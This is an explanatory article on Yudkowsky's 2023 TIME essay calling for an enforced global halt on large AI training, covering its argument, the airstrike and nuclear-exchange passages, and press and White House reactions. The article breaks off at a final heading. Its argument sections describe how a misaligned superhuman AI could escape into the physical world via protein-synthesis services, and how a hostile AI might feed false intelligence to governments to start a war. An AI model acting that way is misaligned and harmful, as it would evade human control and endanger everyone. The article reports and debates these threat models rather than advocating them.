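# Public reaction to the 2023 call for a militarily enforced halt on AI

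## What did the 2023 essay propose?

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* is an essay by the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that TIME magazine published on 29 March 2023. In it, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. He also wrote that governments should be prepared to enforce the halt, as a last resort, with an airstrike on a data center that violated it. Within a week, a reporter raised the essay at a White House press briefing.

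Yudkowsky was already well known in a small research field but little known outside it. In 2000 he founded the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a private research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history, MIRI studied what researchers now call alignment, which is how to build an AI system that reliably pursues what its makers want, even once it is more capable than they are. TIME's author note describes him as a decision theorist who leads research at MIRI, has worked on alignment since 2001 and is widely regarded as a founder of the field.

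He also started LessWrong, a blog and forum, in 2009. A movement called the rationalist community grew up around LessWrong and a few other blogs, and was at first strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to reason better by studying probability theory and the known biases of human judgment. Many of them worried about extinction from AI long before newspapers covered it. The community overlaps heavily with AI safety research and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

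### March 2023

Two events led up to the essay. The first was OpenAI's release of GPT-4, a large language model, on 14 March. Fortune (2023) reported OpenAI's claim that the model scored in the 88th percentile or above on the LSAT (the American law school admission test) and on the SAT's reading and mathematics papers. According to OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-4*, the model also passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%.

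The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to check. The signatories said they did not want AI development in general to stop, only the race toward ever larger and less predictable models.

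The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565. The signatories also included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director.

Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month moratorium. In the TIME essay he writes that the moratorium would be better than none and that he respects those who signed, but that he declined because he thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it". He disagreed partly about which systems matter. The signatories had written of AI that was becoming "human-competitive", while he was concerned with what happens after AI passes human intelligence. He also thought six months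 was far too short. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to GPT-4, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long, or about thirty years.

In a later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalled that TIME gave him only one day to write the piece because it would otherwise no longer have been topical. His recollection fits the text, which refers to the six-month letter as published "today". He added that he had thought he was wording the airstrike clause quite carefully.

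### The argument

The argument starts from how little people understand modern AI systems. Programmers don't write out a system's behavior line by line, but write a fairly short program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do, or why. Yudkowsky grants that a machine could in principle care about human beings, but claims that nobody yet knows how to make one that does.

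Yudkowsky argues that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely have goals its makers did not intend. He thinks its indifference to people would make it dangerous even without malice, writing that "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

He thinks humanity would lose decisively in a conflict with such a machine. He compares it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15 (a chess program far stronger than any human player), or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He also doesn't expect the machine to stay inside its computers. Commercial laboratories already accept DNA sequences by email and make proteins to order, and he thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could use such services to gain a foothold in the physical world.

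The fourth step in the argument is that engineers usually learn from failure but could not do so here, because if the first superhuman system is misaligned, nobody will be left to study what went wrong. The work therefore has to succeed at the first critical attempt, which Yudkowsky calls an extraordinary thing to ask in any science. He says the field would close tomorrow if anyone held it to the engineering standards of an ordinary road bridge.

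In the last step of his argument, he explained why he addressed the public and not the laboratories. Many researchers, he wrote, privately expected a catastrophe but carried on because each believed that others would continue if they quit. He wanted the rest of humanity to solve this collective action problem for the industry. He found no remedy in the companies' own plans. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out alignment, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had in his view no plan at all.

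Yudkowsky concludes that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present circumstances is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He gives no percentage. His argument does not depend on machines being conscious. In an aside, he argues that people who cannot tell whether their own system is self-aware do not know what they are doing, and that this is itself a reason to stop.

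### The measures

The list of demands takes up a few paragraphs near the end. Yudkowsky asks for:

- an indefinite and worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries;
- the shutdown of all large training runs and of all large GPU clusters, the computer farms in which companies produce the most powerful AI systems (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs a great many simple calculations at once);
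- a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, which would move downward over the coming years as training algorithms become more efficient;
- immediate multinational agreements, so that the forbidden work does not simply move to another country;
- the tracking of every GPU sold;
- force against a holdout: if intelligence services report that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike";
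- a diplomacy that presents the danger as common to all nations, and in which allied nuclear powers declare that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Yudkowsky wrote that, with complete freedom to write the laws, he might make one exception for AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. They could not be trained on internet text or to the point where they started talking or planning. He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated matters.

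The ban on military exceptions has a diplomatic purpose. Yudkowsky accepts that the policy might start in the United States, in which case China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. The American government could hardly persuade anyone of that if it stopped its companies but kept a military program going.

Some of this overlaps with the six-month letter, whose signatories also wanted governments to track "large pools of computational capability" and were willing to see a government moratorium. But the letter's pause was temporary and left existing hardware running, and the signatories wrote nothing about what should happen to a country that refused. Yudkowsky's call to close all large clusters seems to go further than a halt on training requires. Companies also use these clusters to run finished models for their customers, so closing all of them would presumably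 interrupt existing services, which he does not discuss in the essay.

The essay omits many other details, as one might expect of a magazine piece with a one-day deadline. Yudkowsky does not give a figure for the ceiling or say what size of training run or cluster counts as large. He also does not say who would keep the register of chips, who would judge whether a foreign building is a rogue data center, what steps would come before an attack, or under what conditions the moratorium could end. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* fills one of these gaps by making clear that an airstrike would follow only if diplomacy had failed.

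### Why chips, and why everywhere

The essay's plan to stop a kind of software consists largely of rules about hardware because of how companies make these systems. In a large training run, thousands of specialized chips process an enormous body of text, and a program repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers so that it predicts the next word a little better. OpenAI and Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, designed a supercomputer to train GPT-4. A second stage of training, on human feedback, then shapes how the model answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's abilities seemed to come mainly from the first stage and that the second did not improve its exam results. If that account of a 2023 model is right, whoever controls the large training run mostly controls what the system will be able to do.

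OpenAI also reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts its text) from models that used 10,000 times less computing power. This gives some support for using computing power as a rough gauge of a system's strength. But the company conceded in the same announcement that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Yudkowsky raises a similar worry, writing that the critical thresholds may not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing. A regulator who cannot tell where the dangerous point lies has a reason to set the limit well below it.

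Chips are also the easiest part of a training run for a government to control. Much of the training text is public, and anyone can use a published method. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that there is plenty of land for data centers, and that if one company closed, its competitors would buy the chips it had planned to buy. If the researcher about to find the next piece of the puzzle dropped out, somebody else would find a different piece a few months later. Chips are the limiting resource, and Nvidia, the leading supplier, was selling all it could make. They are also physical objects with sellers and buyers, so officials can record who has them, which they cannot do with ideas.

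Yudkowsky's proposed limit on computing power falls over time because algorithms improve. As a rough illustration, suppose the strength of a trained system depends on the product *C* × *E*, where *C* is the computing power used and *E* is the efficiency of the algorithm. If better algorithms double *E*, a laboratory under a fixed limit on *C* can train a system that would earlier have taken twice the permitted computing power. To hold the product steady, the regulator has to halve the limit. Yudkowsky gives no schedule for the cuts, and a regulator would have to keep measuring how fast algorithms were improving.

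MIRI has since put a draft treaty online. As Yudkowsky summarizes it, the signatories would gather all the expensive specialized chips used to train or run large AI systems into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision. This goes beyond a register of sales, since inspectors would know where the chips were and what they were being used for. The draft also explicitly covers running large systems, which the TIME essay only implied.

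The essay calls for the halt to be worldwide, and the airstrike clause depends on this demand. Yudkowsky argues that the harm would not stay near its source. He would let customers and the company decide about a product that endangers only willing customers, and would leave products that harm bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, to the city or country where those bystanders live. A superhuman AI could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks treaties should govern it. He writes that if data centers were legal only in Iceland, the system that kills everyone could come from there.

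In his view, partial success also achieves less here than in most political causes. Closing one coal plant somewhat reduces the carbon dioxide in the air, but shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die slightly later. On this reasoning, a single country with enough chips could undo the restraint of all the others, and a treaty would fail if its members had no way to stop such a country.

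In a note dated 31 March 2023, which now accompanies a republished copy of the TIME essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had described a coalition willing to act against a state that stayed outside because a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would not be viable. He had spent twenty years trying to find other options. He did not expect any government to take up the proposal, and wrote in the essay that he and his partner would greet its adoption as a miracle.

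## What does the passage on nuclear exchange say?

The sentences on the airstrike and on the risk of a nuclear exchange caused much of the early argument about the TIME essay. Yudkowsky doesn't mention nuclear weapons in the first or a target in the second, so readers had to work out how the two were related, and they came to very different conclusions.

### The airstrike

The airstrike sentence is a series of commands with no stated subject. It follows a demand for multinational agreements, so the commands are presumably addressed to the governments that have made those agreements. Yudkowsky wants them to act "if intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster". This threshold is low, because the country need not have trained anything on the cluster and the only evidence required is an intelligence report. He also leaves out the word "large", which he used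 to describe clusters a few lines earlier, though he is very unlikely to have meant every university machine room.

He proposes an airstrike but doesn't say what kind of warhead it would use. His mention of a shooting conflict suggests he thought the other country might fight back.

Yudkowsky treats the halt as binding on everyone, which he knew was unusual. He writes of a country "violating" a moratorium it never joined, which is odd because under ordinary treaty law a state cannot breach an agreement it has not signed. In his note of 31 March 2023, he agreed with critics that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and he called a declared intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary".

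Yudkowsky did not define "rogue datacenter" either. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essay, one member took the phrase to mean a reckless private operator, or perhaps a terrorist cell. Another pointed out that unless the operator worked from a ship in international waters, bombing it would be a serious incursion against the country where it was located. Yudkowsky's later wording supports the second commenter. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the target is "an unmonitored datacenter in a non-signatory country". "Unmonitored" is also more useful than "rogue" because it depends on whether inspectors can see what the chips are doing.

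### The ranking and the risk

According to the passage, governments should make explicit in their diplomacy that "preventing AI extinction scenarios is considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear ...". They should also make clear that allied nuclear countries would run "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would reduce the risk of large training runs.

Ranking extinction as worse than a full nuclear exchange is easier to defend than it sounds, because a nuclear exchange might kill billions of people, but extinction would kill everyone and rule out any recovery. Someone can accept that ranking without believing that AI is likely to cause extinction.

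Accepting a risk of nuclear exchange is much harder to defend than ranking extinction as the worse catastrophe, because a large training run is not itself an extinction. Yudkowsky would accept that risk to reduce the risk of large training runs, which he thinks would lead to extinction. Accepting it makes sense only if a forbidden training run has a substantial chance of ending in extinction, which he believes and many of his critics don't.

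He does not say how much risk he means by "some", or who would use nuclear weapons first. When he explained the sentence on 31 March, he added "initiated by the other country" in brackets after "nuclear exchange". Those words are not in the essay, but they are a natural way to complete the sentence, since people usually speak of running a risk of something they hope will not happen.

### Nuclear strikes, conventional strikes or a bluff?

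There are three main ways to read the two sentences together. Yudkowsky might have wanted to use nuclear weapons on violators. He might have wanted to bomb them with conventional weapons even if they had nuclear weapons. Or he might have wanted a threat that nobody would ever have to carry out.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he had written that the world must "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". The writer also quoted both disputed sentences in full, and neither contains such a threat. The writer also misreported the essay's ceiling on computing power as a ceiling on "power draw", which suggests that the article was written quickly.

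The headline is closer to what Yudkowsky wrote. If he ranks preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war, he would choose the war if he had to. But Vice replaced extinction with "developing advanced AI", which Yudkowsky thinks very probably leads to extinction. The article's writer thought that existing systems were "stochastic parrots" with no real mind. A reader who agrees would take the headline to mean that Yudkowsky would accept a nuclear war to stop a better chatbot.

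Yudkowsky made matters worse for himself on Twitter, where someone wrote that he had "gestured at nuclear risk" and asked how many people were allowed to die to prevent AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans). He answered that enough people should survive "to form a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. Humanity would then still have "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post. According to a LessWrong commenter who preserved the wording, he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

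The same commenter had seen no evidence that Yudkowsky wanted a first strike, but thought it fair to conclude that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. This seems right. Asked how many deaths he would tolerate, Yudkowsky restated the essay's ranking in its starkest form, but he did not say that anyone should launch a nuclear weapon.

He rejected the idea of nuclear strikes in the note of 31 March. He wrote that the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him, and that he would have said so very clearly if he had meant to propose breaking it, because it is not something to be vague about. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he called the taboo one of the great triumphs of the period since the Second World War and added that a conventional missile would work quite well against a data center. His explanation deserves some caution because it came after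 the controversy, but it fits the published wording. There is also no obvious military reason to use a nuclear weapon on a data center.

Yudkowsky overstated his case, though, when he wrote that his meaning would be clear to anyone who had not already been lied to about it. A LessWrong member who passed on his clarification thought some of the forum's readers had probably got the idea of nuclear strikes from their own quick reading. These readers knew his work, and most had no wish to misrepresent him. He had written about an airstrike and a nuclear exchange in neighboring paragraphs without a sentence connecting them.

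The text fits conventional strikes much better than nuclear ones. In the same note, Yudkowsky wrote that the allies should destroy the data center even if the non-signatory had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. Some of his harshest critics also read him this way. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum accused him of "nuclear blackmail", but thought the passage made sense only as a threat to bomb data centers in nuclear-armed countries. Another commenter there used the same phrase and at first compared the proposal to China threatening to "nuke" the United States unless it disbanded OpenAI. After rereading the passage, the commenter agreed that Yudkowsky more likely meant conventional bombs, but still called the proposal brinkmanship, because bombing Russia or China is an act of war and could easily end in a nuclear exchange.

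The idea that the sentences describe a deterrent also has some merit. Yudkowsky asked diplomats to make the policy explicit, and he later wrote that a ban would have the best chance of working without force if the great powers showed one another, and everyone else, how frightened they were. He hoped nobody would have to bomb anything, but he wasn't proposing a bluff. He wanted diplomacy to convey the threat "sincerely", and in an addendum of 30 March he wrote that threatening such things and then not having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them.

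Two LessWrong commenters argued over how different Yudkowsky's position is from ordinary nuclear deterrence. One pointed out that most nuclear powers already threaten devastation to prevent the other side's victory, which is hardly saner. The other replied that committing to a terrible act to make a threat credible is different from preferring that act to the thing you want to prevent. Yudkowsky seemed to have that preference. I would add that a sincere preference makes a threat more believable only if the governments making the threat share it.

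Yudkowsky stated the threat so bluntly because he thought wars often start when one country fails to foresee what will make another fight. In a 2026 post he gave the example of Hitler, who on one historical view read Britain's warnings about Poland himself, without having diplomats explain them, and mistook their polite language for conciliation. A commenter disputed this, saying that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing. If the commenter is right, the example does little to support Yudkowsky's case, because plainer wording can help prevent a misunderstanding but is much less useful against an opponent who understands the threat and doesn't believe it.

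### From Russia to North Korea

Yudkowsky has worked through two examples of a nuclear-armed country that refuses to join a halt. In his note of 31 March 2023, the country was Russia, and he supposed that Britain, the United States and China had come to believe that large training runs carried some risk of annihilating humanity. He argued that they would then see it as against their interest to let Russia build a large GPU farm, even if Russia was certain to respond to the farm's destruction with nuclear weapons. He concluded that they should say so well in advance, so that Russia did not count on them to back down. He thought this would hold even if the three countries were wrong about the danger, because avoiding a miscalculation depends on what they believe and how they will act.

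This example goes further than the TIME essay, in which he asked the allies to run some risk of a nuclear exchange. Here, they accept nuclear retaliation as a certainty to avoid "some risk" of extinction. He does not say how large the retaliation would be, and a government would surely want to know whether to expect one warhead or hundreds.

In 2026 Yudkowsky used the example of North Korea, which he described as having around 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center. The United States and China first warn North Korea that it is terrifying them and that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down. If diplomacy fails, they carry out the strike, and North Korea must decide whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, because "that wouldn't end well for them, and they probably know that", but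 he would go ahead even if he turned out to be wrong. He does not think a country should be allowed to break an arrangement that protects all life on Earth because others fear it will use nuclear weapons first.

The order of events makes his meaning much clearer than it was in the essay. The allies attack first, with conventional weapons, and any first use of nuclear weapons comes from the other side. But North Korea is a much easier case than Russia because it has a smaller arsenal, it has to steal its chips, and the two strongest countries in the world are united against it.

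### The problem with ultimatums

The critic who wrote of nuclear blackmail asked readers to imagine the United States as the target of such a proposal. In the critic's scenario, Xi Jinping announces that AI is an imminent threat to humanity and that China will bomb Silicon Valley's data centers unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply at less than 1%.

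American leaders would have good reasons to refuse. They would think China was probably bluffing. If they gave in, China could keep making demands, and other countries would see that the method worked and try it too. Giving in might therefore lead to more threats and a higher chance of war than refusing. The United States would probably speed up its AI research in the hope of finding a defense, with less attention to safety, and move its data centers to places where bombs could not reach them. When the six months ended, China would have to either back down, which would make its next threat less believable, or attack and perhaps start a nuclear war. Either way, the threat would have raised the risk of war without reducing the risk from AI.

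The critic knew that Yudkowsky wanted a treaty among many countries, not a sudden demand from one. But if a nuclear-armed country refused to sign and ignored every other form of pressure, the treaty's members would be in the same position as China in the example. The critic also thought a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options. It could spend billions or even trillions of dollars on alignment research, impose sanctions on the holdout, or cut off the holdout's internet access and chip supply.

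The critic also objected to the words "if intelligence says". A hostile AI that could survive a nuclear war might want to start one, and under this policy it would only have to convince governments that a hidden cluster existed. The critic compared this to the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Yudkowsky's proposed register of chips would help governments check such reports, but they would have no inspectors in a country that refused to join. Neither the essay nor the 2026 post contains an answer to this objection.

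The main reply to the ultimatum objection is that the great powers would be on the same side. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who feared AGI called bombing Chinese data centers "suicidal", arguing that the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as a central goal and that most people cannot see the danger. Another asked why anyone should assume China would miss the risk, since its leaders did not want to die either. A third thought that once the major countries had agreed to a treaty, smaller ones might shut down their data centers, and that if they didn't, diplomacy and probably economic sanctions would come before any military force.

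This reply answers much of the objection. In the critic's example, Xi makes no offer to close China's own data centers. The members of Yudkowsky's treaty would already have accepted the rule they were imposing, so a country that gave in to them would have less reason to expect unrelated demands to follow. A small holdout would also struggle to find a powerful protector. It might still hide its data center, but it would first have to get the chips past governments that were tracking them.

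### If a great power stays out

The reply doesn't help if a great power refuses to join. Yudkowsky does not say in the essay what should happen if China can't be persuaded. As worded, the airstrike sentence applies to any country outside the agreement, so it would apply to China, and also to the United States if other countries made the agreement without it.

The Vice article is more useful here than its account of nuclear threats suggests. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China bomb each other's data centers, and argues that any such strike would start a war. The United States had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, so according to the article it was unlikely to respond to an attack on a data center in San Antonio with less than its full military force. This scenario is a poor description of the plan if both countries have signed a treaty, but a reasonable description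 of what the plan could require if one of them has not.

On LessWrong, someone asked what should happen if China and Russia accepted the halt and the United States refused. An American replied that they would support bombing an American data center, even if it killed many people. Another commenter compared the case to a country developing a virus that kills everyone it infects, despite protests from most of the world, and thought other countries would be within their rights to attack the laboratories if diplomacy failed. These answers are consistent, since they apply the same rule to the commenters' own side, but they don't make the United States any more likely to give way or to limit its response to conventional weapons.

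Yudkowsky also doesn't say what the allies should do after a holdout has used a nuclear weapon. He defends the taboo against first use, but that doesn't settle whether they should respond with nuclear weapons of their own. His remark that retaliation "wouldn't end well" for North Korea implies that somebody would hit back, but he doesn't say who, or with what. The allies could perhaps defeat North Korea without nuclear weapons. With Russia or China, the allies' choice could determine whether "some risk of nuclear exchange" became the full exchange that he ranks just below extinction.

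## How did the White House and the press respond in the first week?

Most of the people who argued over airstrikes and nuclear risk had read the TIME essay. At the White House daily briefing on 30 March 2023, less than a day after the essay went online, a reporter quoted only six words of it, about everyone dying. Nobody in the room brought up what Yudkowsky wanted governments to do.

### The briefing of 30 March

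Yudkowsky's essay in TIME is time-stamped 6:01 p.m. Eastern time on 29 March. At 2:32 p.m. the next day, President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, began a White House briefing (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Her subjects included Russia's recent detention of the Wall Street Journal reporter Evan Gershkovich on espionage charges, a school shooting in Nashville three days earlier, and an accident that had killed nine American soldiers.

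According to the White House transcript, AI came up late, and Peter Doocy, Fox News's White House correspondent, asked five questions about it.

He began with the six-month letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people were warning of profound risks and wanted the government to regulate AI. He asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had already addressed a number of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles published in October 2022. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a single approach to AI, and that she had nothing to announce.

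Doocy then turned to the essay, saying that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was warning that without an indefinite pause on AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre laughed too and told him that his delivery was "quite something".

Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre did not answer the question. She referred again to the process and the Blueprint, and added, "We have seen the letter. We understand what their concerns are."

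Doocy's fourth question was whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Jean-Pierre said the administration was taking the matter "very seriously" but that she did not want to get ahead of its findings. She said Doocy had laid out the risks in "a very dramatic way". He asked whether anything was more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying, and the room laughed again. She agreed that it was "pretty dramatic", thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter apologized for raising "a little more serious topic" and returned to the subject of Gershkovich.

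Jean-Pierre used the phrase "comprehensive process" five times in this exchange. It was a reasonable answer to the first question, which was about regulation, but it barely answered the third. The Blueprint's five principles, as Fox News listed them, cover safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. They are meant to guide how organizations design and use automated systems, and a company could follow them all without asking whether it should build a superhuman AI.

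### What Doocy left out

Nobody at the briefing mentioned the airstrike, the risk of a nuclear exchange, TIME or Yudkowsky's name. The transcribers marked two gaps in Doocy's questions as inaudible, one in his sentence about the six-month letter and the other in his joke about drama, so it is very unlikely that either contained a question about military force.

Doocy also changed the prediction a little. Yudkowsky's was about superhuman AI, but Doocy said everyone would die unless all AI development stopped. A viewer who knew only ChatGPT could easily have thought the expert was afraid of ChatGPT. The question about self-awareness, which has little to do with Yudkowsky's argument, probably added to the confusion.

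These omissions made Doocy's question easier for Jean-Pierre to answer. She could treat the essay as another expression of concern about AI and say that the government was working on it. If Doocy had asked whether the United States would bomb a data center in another country, the Blueprint would not have helped her answer.

She and Doocy had already been discussing the six-month letter, released the day before, so her remark about having "seen the letter" doesn't show that anyone in the White House had read the essay. She gave no sign of knowing that the expert he was quoting had declined to sign that letter.

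### How outlets covered the exchange

Fox News gave the fullest account, though it left out Yudkowsky's reference to an airstrike. It named him, quoted his demand that the moratorium be "indefinite and worldwide", and printed the full sentence containing the six words Doocy had quoted. It also printed the next sentence, in which Yudkowsky calls this outcome "the obvious thing that would happen".

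The Fox article was mainly about government inaction. It described the White House as "largely on the sidelines" while members of both parties called for oversight. It quoted two senators, neither of whom was talking about extinction. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, wanted to hold AI to the ethical and privacy standards that apply to other activities, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, planned a series of hearings.

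The Independent focused on the laughter. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means...*, put both the laugh and the prediction of universal death in the headline. He also wrote that the White House had seen the letter "from the institute", meaning Yudkowsky's. This confused the essay with the six-month letter and gave readers the impression that the administration had responded to Yudkowsky directly.

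Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* is mostly a transcript of the exchange, introduced with jokes about a "robot apocalypse". Neither Mediaite nor the Independent mentioned the use of force.

The briefing took place on Thursday, as Fox reported and the date on the archived transcript confirms, but both outlets also said it was on Friday. Jean-Pierre closed by wishing reporters a great weekend, which may have contributed to the mistake.

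### The first reports of the essay itself

Outlets that covered the essay directly were more likely to mention the proposed use of force, though not all did. The technology news site Slashdot posted a summary within hours, titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down*. The headline came from the essay, so the summary led with the shutdown. It then turned to the prediction of extinction, remarking that Yudkowsky "cranks up the rhetoric to 100", and quoted at length from his argument that humanity was not ready to build superhuman AI. It included none of his proposed measures.

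Slashdot's readers started arguing that night. One, who favored strict regulation, thought the talk of killing everyone came across as "an irrational panic attack" or a ploy for headlines. Another replied that Yudkowsky was a serious expert who had thought about the subject for a long time. A third argued that these systems only produce text when someone asks for it and have no will of their own. Someone replied that it would not be hard to connect a system's output to something that acts on it.

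Several others criticized the ban, arguing that a country that regulates AI restrains only itself while others take over the work, or that a prohibition would drive research underground, where it would get even less scrutiny. Yudkowsky shared the first worry, which is why he wanted the halt to be worldwide and backed by force. His critics on Slashdot might have disliked that answer even more than the ban, but the summary didn't mention it.

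Business Insider reported all three parts. Bhaimiya, in *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology* "for over 20 years", opened with the call to shut everything down, then reported the extinction sentence and quoted the airstrike sentence in full. She didn't comment on the airstrike sentence or ask anyone else to, and she left out the passage on nuclear exchange.

She wrote more about Yudkowsky himself. She called his warnings "bombastic" and noted that Bloomberg had described him as an "AI Doomer" earlier that month. She also repeated a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Bloomberg's reporter had taken the remark as a jab implying that Yudkowsky's warnings had only sped up the technology.

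Other outlets led with the use of force. Futurism framed an early report around bombing data centers, and Vice put nuclear war in its headline. People who followed the story in its first days could therefore come away with quite different ideas of what Yudkowsky had said. Those who saw the briefing clip heard that he predicted AI would kill everyone, while Vice's readers learned that he would accept a nuclear war to stop it.

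### Why did people laugh?

The clip dismayed some of Yudkowsky's sympathizers. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, one commenter compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satirical film in which two astronomers cannot get the president or the press to take an approaching comet seriously. The commenter hoped for a better ending, in which people heed the warning.

The other obvious explanation for the laughter is that people didn't think the claim was serious. Mediaite's jokes fit this, and so does the next reporter's apology for changing to a more serious topic, although that topic was the arrest of a colleague, and almost anything might have seemed frivolous by comparison.

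Doocy's delivery explains at least some of the laughter. Asking whether the death of everyone on Earth "does not sound good" is a deadpan joke, and Jean-Pierre's first response was about how he had said it. The official transcript puts the first laughter after the joke, while Mediaite's has people laughing once at the prediction and again at the joke. If Mediaite is right, the prediction alone was enough to make them laugh. They certainly laughed when Doocy repeated the prediction a minute later, but by then they may have been enjoying the routine.

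*Open the AI Doors*, an optimistic RealClearBooks op-ed about AI from 10 April 2023, also objected to the laughter, but for a different reason. It "saw nothing to chuckle at" because overly dire warnings might lead governments to halt a powerful technology. Its writer thought Yudkowsky was wrong but might still get his way.

### Signs of attention from the powerful

A few hours after the briefing, the Twitter account BigTechAlert, which posts about whom prominent technology figures follow, reported that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky. The post's ID number dates it to early on 31 March, Greenwich time. The news gave some of Yudkowsky's supporters hope. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who had feared that the essay would alienate people began to see a path to far more investment in alignment research, and thought the essay might catch the attention of other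 rich and powerful people who wanted AI to go well.

One follow is weak evidence for that, since people also follow accounts out of curiosity or to keep an eye on opponents. Another member linked the news to a February report that Amazon was working with the startup Hugging Face on a rival to ChatGPT, which gave Bezos an ordinary business reason to take an interest. The follow still suggests that the essay, or the fuss about it, had reached one of the richest people in the industry within about 30 hours.

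### What did the administration think?

There is little public record of the response. Fox News asked Jean-Pierre whether the White House was concerned about the speed of AI development, and she referred its reporters to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security and foreign policy. More than 24 hours later, the council had not commented on the call for a moratorium. Officials may have thought the idea absurd or may not have had time to form a view, but the lack of comment by then is weak evidence for either.

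Biden himself was a little more forthcoming. On 4 April he met his council of science and technology advisers to discuss AI, and when a reporter asked whether it was dangerous he said, "It remains to be seen. Could be." Miller (2023), in *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address the risks*, listed society, the economy and national security among Biden's concerns. Biden clearly did not dismiss the dangers of AI, but these concerns don't show that he believed it might kill everyone.

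The subject came up again in White House briefings that spring. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI companies, and PBS carried that day's briefing as *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* (2023). At the end of the month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, then told reporters that the government took the issue "extremely seriously", according to Fox News. He probably said this on 31 May, when the White House transcript shows him taking questions alongside Jean-Pierre.

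Mowshowitz (2023) contrasted this reaction with the one in March in *AI #14*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, writing, "This time, when the question was asked at the White House, no one laughed." He found this hopeful. The chief executives of the three leading AI laboratories had now signed the warning, which made it much harder to treat as a joke. It was also far easier for a government to take seriously, because it did not ask anyone to stop training AI systems or bomb a data center.

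## Was the essay a call for violence?

In early April 2023, about a week after the TIME essay appeared, the American writer Mike Solana, who runs the technology and politics newsletter Pirate Wires, accused Yudkowsky of justifying violence and warned that someone would die because of it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar charge in June, and later that year so did the philosopher Émile Torres, whose politics are very different. Yudkowsky and his defenders answered that he had asked for a treaty, that all law ultimately rests on force, and that people don't normally describe a proposed law as a call for violence.

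### Solana's warning

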